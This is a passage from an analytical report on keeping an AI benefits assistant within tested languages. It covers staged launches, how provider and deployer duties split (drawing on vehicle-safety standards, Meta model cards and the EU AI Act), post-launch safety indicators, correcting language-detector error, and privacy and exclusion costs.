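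3. *It widens only when new evidence is in.* A new language waits for its own results, even if the launch date passes.

Siri AI's language list may meet the first condition, but Apple's announcements don't include the test results needed to confirm it. The EU limit doesn't meet it, because it varies by device and law even when the language is the same. The German and Dutch trials suggest that the second condition isn't met, at least in the Mac test version. Checking the language of each message would have caught both, since long passages of German or Dutch are easy to distinguish from English.

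The third condition is hard to judge from outside. Apple announced a month in advance that five languages would launch in October. It could have done so because it had finished testing them or because it planned to release them regardless. Announcing a date can also make it expensive to wait. Lautier's *Siri sur iPhone 16* reports that in November 2026, investigators at South Korea's competition authority recommended fining Apple over its iPhone 16 advertising. They found that Apple had advertised that a Siri able to understand personal context in Korean would arrive in early April 2025, but released it in October 2026. Apple disputes their report, and the authority has not yet ruled. A developer that wants to be able to hold back a language should advertise it only after it has passed its tests.

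Meta's limit to text comes closer to enforcement than its list of six languages. If the product has no way to attach an image, no user can attach one, whatever Meta's reason for the limit. But Meta's aim of parity with the United States is about which functions the product offers, and achieving it would not show that images are as safe in Italian as in English.

Judging by Google's public account, Bard's expansion in May 2023 met none of the three conditions. Google widened the country list far beyond places where most people speak one of Bard's three languages, and a reviewer can't tell from its commitment to quality what evidence a new language needed.

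These verdicts concern what the companies made public. A failure means that another developer can't cite the launch as proof that a country or language list keeps untested languages out. It doesn't mean that the product was unsafe, because none of the launches came with a safety case that relied on the language limit.

### Whether staged launches produce the evidence

Supporters of staged launches can argue that the third condition gets the order wrong, because some evidence exists only after a launch. Test prompts have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows exactly how residents will phrase their questions until they start asking. A small first stage can expose faults before they reach millions of people, and the developer can use what it learns to improve the tests for later stages.

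The argument holds for ordinary use. Suppose the agency opens the assistant to a small group and collects 10,000 messages in Spanish. If the gate wrongly rejects 100 of them, the agency can estimate the false rejection rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. It also learns which abbreviations, programme names and English words people use.

The same 10,000 messages provide much less evidence about rare harms. If one message in a thousand is a harmful request, they contain about ten, and ten refusals out of ten would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. Written tests are faster and safer, because the agency would need about 300,000 messages to collect 300 harmful requests, and it would expose the public to the assistant's failures in the meantime.

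Each stage of a launch also produces evidence mainly about the languages it includes. A month of English conversations can reveal a faulty tool or a new kind of jailbreak, but it can't show whether the guard model detects the same jailbreak in Korean. To gather evidence from conversations, the developer also has to be able to see what users write. Apple says that when its servers handle a request, they don't store the user's personal data or make it available to Apple. That protects users, but Apple then has to learn about failures in other ways, such as tests and user reports.

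A launch order based on commercial priority can still meet all three conditions. Critics can argue that commercial priority sets the order in any case, and the pattern in Siri AI's languages gives them some support. But a company can choose Korean before German because it expects to sell more phones, and still refuse to release Korean until it has the test results. The order becomes a safety problem when the company starts the next stage based on the date alone, or when users can still type in a language of little commercial value that the company never tests.

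The agency can collect real messages in a new language without showing residents untested answers. Caseworkers would continue to answer residents who write in Haitian Creole, while the assistant drafts a reply to each message for only a reviewer who reads the language to see. The agency would also write tests for harmful requests that rarely appear in ordinary traffic. It would change the gate only when both sets of results met the limits in its scope statement.

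## How duties divide between model providers and deployers

Before the agency can bring Haitian Creole into scope, someone has to test the model in that language. The provider knows which languages it has tested, and the agency knows who its residents are. Nobody will run the tests if the provider assumes that the agency will test any further language its residents use, and the agency assumes that nobody would sell a model that writes fluent Haitian Creole but is unsafe in it.

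*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of a supply chain may not know about the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when components interact, for example if the provider tested its model with one guard model but the agency installs a cheaper one. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the related criticism that evaluations cover the underlying model or the deployed application but miss the components in between and how they interact.

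Proposals for AI safety cases don't settle how model providers and deployers should divide the work. Buhl and colleagues define developers as organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, and explicitly exclude those that build products on top of these systems. The county agency therefore falls outside their definition, even though it is the party that knows about the Haitian Creole speakers.

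### Parts built for an unknown vehicle

The car industry has the same problem, because a chip maker may design a microcontroller without knowing which vehicle it will go into or what it will control. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its supplier writes down assumptions of use, the conditions under which its safety claims hold. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's safety documents, makes the integrator (whoever builds the part into a larger system) responsible for verifying and fulfilling each one. The supplier usually lists the assumptions in a safety manual, which the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines as a description of the constraints and activities that integration requires.

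The scheme also covers software. In Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, Dave Hughes describes a component that handles network traffic. Its supplier might assume a certain type of microcontroller and the presence of a timer. The integrator then has to:

1. check that the target system meets the assumptions;
2. check that the component's specification matches what the product needs;
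3. verify that the component runs correctly on the target;
4. test it as part of the finished product.

For the third step, the supplier provides tests that let the integrator confirm the component still behaves as it did during development. Hughes runs a company that sells such software, but Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline*, for an open-source vehicle software project, also requires checking assumptions.

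The part of the standard that explains these elements (ISO, 2018) is guidance, and the other parts take precedence if they conflict with it. A more serious weakness is that the supplier has to guess how others will use its product, so its list of assumptions will omit any that nobody thought of. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes using an assurance case (a broader term for a safety case) to look for such omissions on both sides. A reviewer would ask whether the manufacturer had considered everything relevant about the setting, and whether the supplier had done the same for how its component would be integrated. For example, if a model's provider never thought about code-mixing, a reviewer who knows the county could still notice the omission.

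Hughes's second step is harder to apply to language models. Network software has a detailed specification, and he wants every requirement in it traced to a test. No one can write a comparable specification of every request a model should refuse. A provider can state how often its model refused a described set of requests in each language, which is weaker, but an integrator can still check it.

### Assumptions of use for the benefits assistant

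In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that frontier developers supply each model with a component safety case that states the assumptions about its use, the integrator's obligations and the model's known failure modes. Evaluation results should apply to an identified configuration, so that customers can tell when a change has made the results out of date.

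The recommendation came from a 12-week exercise about a fictional company, RobotCorp, wanting to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and found three obstacles. The main claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive. The team took the case's threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. There were also unresolved objections to the case. A desk exercise can't show that component cases would work in practice, but the first two obstacles would remain even if the original case were sound.

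The agency could face both problems with language. A provider's tests might rely on a language filter that exists only in its own chat app, or they might show a failure rate of at most 5 per cent when the agency needs at most 1 per cent. The table applies the vehicle scheme to an invented statement from the model's provider.

| Provider's assumption | What the agency has to show | Position now |
|---|---|---|
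| Users write in English, Spanish or French, one language per conversation | The gate keeps out other languages and mixtures | Not shown, because the gate is untested |
| No images or audio reach the model | The product has no upload button or microphone | Shown |
| A named guard model screens messages and answers | The agency runs the same version, policy text and thresholds | Shown, until someone translates the policy into Spanish |
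| The model can't change any records | The leaflet search is its only tool | Shown |
| The model runs in the version and numerical precision tested | The agency records both and checks them after each change | Shown for the current version |
| Harmful requests resemble those in the provider's tests, such as requests for malware | The agency's four kinds of request are similar | Not met, so the agency ran its own 2,400 tests |

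The agency keeps French out of scope because it lacks validated graders for the language. When an assumption fails, the agency can change the product to satisfy it, produce the missing evidence, or ask the provider to extend its evidence. The last row shows why a provider's evidence is rarely enough by itself, since a company selling a general-purpose model is unlikely to have tested requests to claim food aid in a neighbour's name.

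### What Meta's model cards and licences state

Model cards, which developers publish with their models, are the closest existing equivalent to a safety manual. Two from Meta show how much they can differ. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* describes a model released in April 2025, and *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes one released in August 2026.

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in the training data | 200 | More than 100 |
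| Languages listed as supported | 12, including Spanish and French | None listed |
| Other languages | Out of scope, though developers may fine-tune for them | Performance "may degrade" outside a "strongly supported set" |
| Channels | Text and images, tested with up to five images | Text and images, with audio unsupported |
| Who answers for additional languages | The developer using the model | The developer using the model |

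The Llama 4 card comes close to an assumption of use. It excludes "languages or capabilities beyond those explicitly referenced as supported", and Haitian Creole isn't among the 12 supported languages. Muse Glimmer's card never identifies the strongly supported set, so the agency couldn't tell whether Spanish belongs to it. In that card, Meta acknowledges that it hasn't evaluated every language in the training data, and tells developers to run safety tests in their "proposed languages". The advice is sound, but an integrator can't verify an assumption the supplier hasn't stated.

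Neither card gives safety results by language. Meta tested Llama 4's safety together with Llama Guard 3, so an agency that uses the model without that guard is not using the setup Meta tested. Meta also ran its reported tests on a 16-bit version of the model, but it offers compressed versions that need less memory. For Muse Glimmer, Meta measured an average loss from compression of 0.2 or 1.0 per cent across 15 common benchmarks, depending on the version, but the model's refusals in Spanish could have worsened by more than that.

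Support for a language may not cover every modality either. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says Llama 4 supports 12 languages "for text to text applications", but the list in the model card omits this limit. An agency that read only the card might wrongly conclude that Meta's support for Spanish extends to photographs of letters written in Spanish.

The Llama 4 card also suggests a system prompt. It lists the 12 languages and instructs the model to respond in the language the user writes in, unless the user asks otherwise, but it doesn't instruct the model to decline other languages. An agency that copied the prompt would therefore be instructing the model to answer Haitian Creole speakers in Haitian Creole, a language the card excludes.

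The Llama 4 licence supplies the model "as is" and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. It has no language clause of its own, though it incorporates a separate use policy. Companies that host the model can pass the limits on. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, repeats Meta's out-of-scope clause. But once a developer has downloaded a Llama model, Meta can't see prompts or outputs, so it can't tell whether anyone is using the model in Haitian Creole, and the agency would have to enforce the limit itself.

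### What the EU AI Act requires

The county agency is in the United States, but a similar agency in an EU country would have to follow the EU AI Act. The Act defines "provider" more broadly than this section does, covering both the supplier of a general-purpose model and anyone who builds an AI system on such a model and puts it into service under their own name. An EU agency that built the benefits assistant itself would be both its provider and its deployer.

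The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that only uses leaflets to answer questions probably isn't high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the agency let it assess rent-support applications.

| Provision | Main requirement | Names modality? | Names language? |
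|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Data for high-risk systems must suit the purpose, the people and the setting | No | No |
| Article 13 | Instructions for high-risk systems must state tested accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | No | No |
| Article 25 | Certain changes make another party the provider of a high-risk system | No | No |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No |
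| Article 53 and Annex XII | They must also inform those who build systems on the model | Yes | No |

A model's provider must therefore state whether the model handles text or images, but the Act has no matching requirement to list the languages tested. Two of its articles could plausibly be read to cover language, though neither does so explicitly. Article 10 requires data to reflect the geographical and contextual setting of a high-risk system, and test data in English alone would be hard to defend for a system meant for Spanish speakers. Article 53 requires providers to supply system builders with information that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider that knew its model's refusals were weak in Spanish would struggle to justify leaving this out.

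The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, adds a standard documentation form on which providers state input and output modalities and their maximum sizes. The form includes language, along with subject area and geography, among the characteristics to cover in a general description of the data. A provider could complete it by writing "more than 100 languages" without saying which of them it had used to test refusals.

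Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence probably qualifies. If so, Meta could lawfully provide less information about the model than Annex XII would otherwise require.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery.

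### When adding a language could make a deployer the provider

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the central rule of Article 25 is that a downstream party becomes the provider of a high-risk system it substantially modifies. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. No authority appears to have ruled on whether adding a language qualifies, so the following is an interpretation.

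Suppose an EU agency buys a finished system for assessing benefit claims, and the instructions limit it to French and Dutch. The agency then fine-tunes it to accept Haitian Creole. The Act defines intended purpose to include the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, so the change arguably alters that purpose. The change could also affect compliance, because the accuracy figures in the instructions no longer cover the whole system. The agency would probably become the provider and have to assess and document the system again.

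The result could be different if the original provider had planned to add Haitian Creole and had covered it in the assessment. It would also be less clear if the instructions didn't mention language, since the agency could argue that it hadn't changed any stated condition. Suppliers therefore have a reason to list the languages they cover, because a stated limit makes it easier to show who exceeded it. Deployers also have a reason to ask for the list, since the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions.

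Adding Haitian Creole to the leaflet assistant wouldn't by itself have this effect, because translating answers about opening hours doesn't make a system high-risk. Fine-tuning is also very unlikely to make the agency the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modifier as the model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. If computing power is proportional to the number of tokens, the agency would need more than 13 trillion tokens to cross that threshold, over 130,000 times as many as in a Haitian Creole data set of 100 million.

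### Who should pay to test a new language

The case for placing these duties on the provider is that only the provider can change how the original model was trained, and one set of its tests can serve every customer. Barrett and colleagues call it a major structural problem that millions of deployers must build safety cases for a technology whose provider supplies no component safety case. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a downstream organisation as a system's owner doesn't by itself make that organisation responsible for layers it can't control.

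The deployer, however, chooses whom to serve and has access to the residents, caseworkers and local knowledge. A provider can't test the agency's guard policy or anticipate fraud involving a particular county form. A provider that gives its model away, as Meta does with Muse Glimmer, also has no licence fees to pay for the tests. Requiring providers to test every language their models can write might also lead them to list fewer supported languages.

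Sharing the work between provider and deployers could reduce the total number of tests. Suppose 50 agencies want to add Haitian Creole, and each needs 1,200 tests for general harms and 1,200 for harms specific to its service. If every agency runs all its own tests, they run 120,000 in total. If the provider runs the general tests once for everyone, the total falls to 61,200. The reduction is smaller if the agencies use system prompts or guards so different that the provider's results no longer apply to their products.

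*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By that standard, a provider that advertises a language should pay for general safety tests in it, because the provider invited people to use the model in that language and can correct it. The agency should pay to test its own four kinds of request, the gate and the finished product. If the provider excludes a language and the agency goes ahead alone, the agency has to pay for all the testing, though several agencies could share the cost.

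Cost is a poor reason for a provider to withhold test results it already has. If the provider has tested its model in Haitian Creole and found that it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, telling the agency costs almost nothing and could prevent a harmful launch. Commercial secrecy may justify keeping the test prompts private, but sharing the failure rate for each language would reveal much less than sharing the prompts.

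### When the provider updates the model

All of this evidence concerns a particular version. A provider that hosts the model can replace it overnight, and an update that improves the average result may still weaken refusals in Spanish. The agency's scope statement assumes that this won't happen without notice, but an assumption in the agency's own document doesn't bind the provider. The agency needs a contract that provides for:

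- an identifier for each version of the model and of any guard supplied with it;
- notice before a change, including changes to the list of supported languages;
- continued access to the old version while the agency repeats its tests;
- the provider's own test results for the new version, separately for each language.

Hughes describes a stricter arrangement for vehicle software. His company keeps a separate copy of the component for each project, so the manufacturer can approve every change. But the company then has to repeat each correction in every copy. A model provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to maintain a separate model for each, but it could keep a few dated versions available for a fixed period.

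A short test can show whether an update has clearly made things worse. If the new version complies with 5 per cent of harmful Spanish requests, 100 varied prompts have a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. If it complies with 1 per cent, the chance is only 63 per cent. The agency can therefore use the short test to reject a bad update quickly, but it needs the full 2,400 tests before it can repeat its 1 per cent claim for the new version. Some of the prompts should be new, in case the old ones are in the training data.

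A downloaded model doesn't change until the agency changes it, so test evidence stays valid longer but corrections take longer to arrive. Files other than the model can also change. Meta corrected the template that arranges messages for Muse Glimmer because earlier files could leave conflicting instructions about how much the model should reason, and it advised people who had downloaded those files to download them again. The agency should record a digital fingerprint of each file, because the model's name alone wouldn't identify which files its tests had covered.

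Sometimes the agency can't wait for the full tests, for example when an update fixes a serious security flaw. It could then install the update and temporarily limit the assistant to its menu of checked answers, with caseworkers handling everything else.

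## Checking after launch that use stays within the scope

Suppose the agency has tested its gate and launched the assistant. Its contract with the provider covers changes to the model, but no contract can control which residents write to the assistant or which languages they use. The agency therefore has to keep checking that the assumptions in its scope statement still hold.

### Indicators tied to claims

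UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires makers to check use after launch with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post on vehicle safety, adds that a number with no threshold or no claim isn't an SPI. For example, a monthly count of Haitian Creole messages becomes an SPI only when the agency ties it to a claim and sets the count at which that claim would be false.

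Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

A claim can also be false while its indicator looks normal. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of these raises an alarm when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. If a resident received a harmful answer in Haitian Creole while the agency's count of false acceptances looked normal, the agency would need better indicators as well as a better gate. Ratiu and colleagues analyse the reasoning behind SPIs without data from vehicles in use, so how often SPIs warn in time remains an open question.

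*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applied the idea to AI. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, safety arguments are written in a form that software can check, SPIs link their claims to live measurements, and revision of the case is partly automated. The paper's worked example concerns cyber risk. Lee and colleagues propose three additional tools: a builder that updates the case after each round of tests or monitoring, a validator for government or independent reviewers, and a registry of approved versions. Such tools could alert the agency when the evidence no longer supports a claim, but someone would still have to write and grade new tests in Spanish.

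The case should also state in advance what would invalidate it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this because the safety case relied on the model lacking some abilities that Google DeepMind was working to improve. Similarly, an argument that relied on a model's poor Haitian Creole would fail once the provider improved the model's command of the language.

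### Indicators for the benefits assistant

The agency could start with these indicators. The thresholds are invented.

| Indicator | Claim or assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages in each excluded language | Caseworkers can answer everyone the gate turns away | Haitian Creole above 3% for two months |
| Images or recordings that reach the model | Those channels are closed | One |
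| False acceptances found by human reviewers | The gate detects out-of-scope messages often enough | Above the rate allowed in the safety case |
| Disagreement between the guard and a second guard, by language | The guard still works as it did in tests | Twice the rate before launch |
| Fallback conversations with no reply before a deadline | The fallback leads to a safe state | 1 in 200 |
| Confirmed harmful answers, by language | The assistant complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests | More than that limit allows |

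The last indicator needs data from many conversations. The 2021 post makes the same point about a vehicle fleet that is allowed one incident per 100 million kilometres, since a single incident may be the one allowed. Similarly, one harmful answer in Spanish doesn't show that the rate is above the 1 per cent limit, although the agency should still investigate it.

To find false acceptances, people have to read a sample of the messages the gate accepted. With the earlier illustrative threshold of 0.80, the gate accepts 972,200 of every million messages, of which 2,000 are out of scope. A random sample of 1,000 accepted messages would contain about two out-of-scope messages. If reviewers found two, the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 per cent, a range too wide to be useful.

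Reviewers can find more false acceptances by reading more of the messages that the gate accepted with a probability below 0.95. These make up only 4 per cent of accepted messages but include 1,200 of the 2,000 false acceptances, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 30. The other 800 are among the 931,800 messages accepted with a probability of 0.95 or above, and a sample of 1,000 from that group has a 42 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about nine, but a bilingual reviewer would need about 14 hours to read it at five seconds per message.

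*A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) reports a smaller check of this kind. Two researchers labelled 250 random greetings by hand and found that every greeting the detector had labelled English was English. But about 83 per cent of the site's characters had English greetings, so the sample probably contained only about 43 in other languages. Even with no errors among those 43, the detector could be mislabelling up to 7 per cent of non-English greetings as English.

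Guard disagreement takes less work to measure because software can run a second guard on a sample of messages. If disagreement rises in Spanish but not in English, that suggests that residents' Spanish messages or one of the guards has changed. The rise doesn't show which guard is right, and two guards that both miss a new kind of fraud will agree. Reviewers should read some messages on which the guards agree as well as those on which they differ.

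Someone who reads no English may never find the complaint form, so an absence of complaints in Haitian Creole is weak evidence that there are no problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report incidents. They must also notify the authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The county agency isn't bound by the code, but it could similarly ask caseworkers and community groups for reports.

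### How far use can depart from tests

An English test set can miss much of an assistant's use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, which offered people free chatbot access if they agreed to share their chats. Although Australia's institutions work mainly in English, only 60.7 per cent of the conversations were in English. Another 11.3 per cent were in Persian and 5.7 per cent in Chinese, and a detector found 65 languages in all. A developer who had tested only the three most common languages would have no evidence for 22 per cent of the conversations.

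Persian's share probably reflects who found the free service more than who lives in Australia. Other collections have a different mix. In *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, 61.8 per cent of conversations are in English and 18.0 per cent in Japanese, with every other language below 3 per cent. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. English made up 76.3 per cent of them, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users, while Arabic and Hindi appeared once each. The agency can't take its expected shares from any of these collections and has to measure its own traffic.

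The logs also understate demand in languages the model handles badly, because people switch to English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, more people used it mainly in English than estimates of the number of English speakers would suggest. Most languages in which models scored below about 65 per cent on a multilingual knowledge test had less than a hundredth of English's use. Above that level, use generally rose with the score. The study can't show that better models caused the extra use, but if they did, an update that improves a model's Haitian Creole could also bring the agency more messages in that language.

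One person may also use several languages. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, found that 95 per cent of users wrote to chatbots in Italian and 52 per cent also used English, often preferring English for work and Italian for personal matters. So a resident who writes in English about a job may write in another language about a family problem.

None of these collections is a reliable record of misuse. WildChat's non-toxic release, for example, leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so it can't show which languages people choose for harmful requests.

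### Correcting a count for detector error

The share of messages that the gate turns away isn't the share that is out of scope, because the gate makes both kinds of error. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a correction that dates from 1978. For the gate, sensitivity is the share of out-of-scope messages that it turns away, and specificity is the share of in-scope messages that it accepts. The observed share combines correct and false rejections:

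observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The illustrative gate rejects 2.78 per cent of messages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The true share of out-of-scope messages is therefore (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178 / 0.89, or 2 per cent.

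When few messages are out of scope, the estimated share depends almost entirely on the specificity. In the earlier case where 0.1 per cent of messages are out of scope, the gate turns away about 1.09 per cent. If the agency then used a specificity of 0.989 instead of 0.99, the formula would give a negative share. When the true share is 2 per cent, the same error only lowers the estimate to 1.9 per cent.

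More traffic doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the tests of the gate. Suppose the agency measured specificity on 1,000 in-scope messages and sensitivity on 300 out-of-scope ones. Even with a million live messages, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. An estimated out-of-scope share of 2 per cent means roughly 1.3 to 2.7 per cent, and an estimate of 0.1 per cent can't be distinguished from zero. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points at a share of 0.1 per cent would take about 190,000 hand-checked in-scope messages.

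Edwards and colleagues' own example has this problem. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3 per cent tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent with a standard error of 3.7 points. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

For a rare language, the agency can get a better bound on the detector's false positive rate from the traffic itself. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* assumed that every positive result in Slovakia's mass testing might be false, which put an upper limit on the test's false positive rate. If the detector labels 0.05 per cent of a large number of messages Haitian Creole, it can't be giving that label to much more than 0.05 per cent of messages in other languages. This works for one label at a time, but errors add up across labels. If the detector has 200 rare-language labels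 and wrongly gives each one to 0.01 per cent of messages, it mislabels 2 per cent of messages in total. Such errors may inflate counts like WildChat's 65 languages.

The correction also assumes that the gate's overall error rates stay the same, but if they differ by language, they can change when the mix of languages does. Suppose the gate wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of English messages and 3 per cent of Spanish ones. If 80 per cent of in-scope messages are in English and the rest are in Spanish, the average is 1 per cent, as in the example. If Spanish then grows to 40 per cent of in-scope messages, the average rises to 1.5 per cent and the gate turns away 3.27 per cent of all messages. With the old specificity, the formula gives an out-of-scope share of 2.55 per cent when the true share is still 2 per cent, so the agency would mistake growth in Spanish for growth in excluded languages.

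Sensitivity causes the opposite error when the growth is in a language that the gate catches only half the time, because the corrected figure will miss much of that growth. Edwards and colleagues' remedy is to apply the formula separately to each group, using that group's own error rates. The agency could do this for visitors to the English and Spanish versions of its website, since it knows, without relying on the detector, which version each resident used.

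### Events that reopen the case

| Event | What to retest | Until the results are in |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All 2,400 refusal tests and the check on answer language | Keep the old version or use the menu of checked answers |
| New guard version, policy text or threshold | Harmful and harmless messages in each language, then the guard and model together | Keep the old guard |
| New language detector | False acceptances and false rejections by language, and the rates used in the correction | Keep the old detector |
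| New channel | Every component in that channel for each language, then the finished product | Keep the channel closed |
| Rising share of an excluded language | The gate in that language, and the fallback at the higher volume | Add caseworkers or interpreters |
| Incident in an uncovered language | The gate on variants of the message, and the model and guard in that language | Tighten the gate or use only the menu |

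A rising share of out-of-scope messages matters even if the gate stays as accurate. If that share grows from 2 to 4 per cent of traffic, false acceptances double from 2,000 to 4,000 per million messages. Caseworkers also receive 18,000 more correctly rejected messages per million, which take 1,800 hours to handle at six minutes each.

An incident in Haitian Creole would cast doubt on the assumption that the gate catches enough out-of-scope messages, though it wouldn't refute the claim about typed English and Spanish. The agency should search its records for similar messages and test the detector on related languages, where it may make the same mistake.

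Changes in how the agency runs the service can also undermine the safety case. For example, if the agency ended its evening caseworker shift, the languages and channels in the scope statement would stay the same, but the fallback might no longer reach a safe state. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells help with safety cases, recommends linking a vehicle's safety case to a description of how people operate the service as well as to the vehicle's operating domain.

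Staff would learn to ignore alarms if there were too many. If the agency checks 20 indicators a month and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get one false alarm a month on average. The agency could set a lower threshold that prompts an investigation and a higher one that restricts the product. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions such as lower speeds, a smaller operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. UL 4600 requires makers to link safety performance indicator data to the configuration that produced it. If the agency records the model, guard and detector versions with each measurement, it can tell whether a change began with an update.

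### Privacy limits on logging language

A record of the language someone writes in can reveal their ethnic origin. If nearly everyone in the county who writes in Haitian Creole is of Haitian descent, a log that links the language to benefits accounts is in effect a list of Haitian residents. Some of them may avoid the assistant if they fear that another part of government could see the log.

Most of the indicators don't need such a list. Monthly counts for each language are enough to follow traffic, and reviewers can check false acceptances using messages with the names removed. Daepp and Slaughter's study is a good example of how to handle the text. Software removed personal details, irreversible codes replaced user identities, and the researchers deleted the conversations after classifying them. They also excluded countries with fewer than 50 users.

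A minimum group size hides the rarest languages, which are also the least likely to have test results. The agency could publish counts for these languages quarterly instead of monthly, or combine several languages in public reports and give the separate figures only to the safety team. Replacing names with codes isn't enough, since a few details about a family's case may identify the family in a small community.

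Reviewing accounts that the gate often rejects is a sensible way to look for attackers, but residents who write in Haitian Creole will also have many rejections, so the review would single them out because of their language. The agency should instead look for signs of evasion, such as the same request disguised in several ways, and should not count rejections of ordinary messages in an excluded language.

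## What a narrow scope costs speakers of excluded languages

The agency's monitoring can count the Haitian Creole messages the gate turns away, but it can't track what happened to the people who wrote them. Some will have reached a caseworker, and others may have given up. The count would also miss anyone who never wrote because a neighbour told them the assistant didn't understand Haitian Creole.

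### Who is left out, and how

The scope statement openly excludes residents who write in Haitian Creole. They can at least learn this from the fixed message and look for help elsewhere. People whose language is on the list can also lose access. The gate may reject Spanish messages that leave out accents or mix in English, since detectors do worse on informal and mixed text. The guard model may block a harmless question, which some guards do more often in some languages than in others. The agency may also leave out a function for some languages. If it offered voice input only in English, for example, a Spanish speaker who has trouble typing would get little use from the assistant.

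In Senegal, a list of supported languages can miss many people. More than 80 per cent of the population speaks Wolof as a first or second language, but French is the only language of administration, according to Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. Schools taught whole generations only in French, so few people follow the official Wolof spelling, and city dwellers mix in a lot of French. Many people who can't read French but went to Quranic schools write in Ajami, an Arabic-based alphabet. Speakers of Diola, another national language, rarely write it. A product that accepted only typed Wolof in Latin script would therefore exclude Wolof speakers who write only in Ajami, and probably some who don't follow the official spelling. Adding typed Diola would help few Diola speakers.

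The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much support it gets. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (on logarithmic scales). Occhini and colleagues point out that a listed model shows only that someone made an effort, and the model may work badly.

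### Which harms researchers have measured

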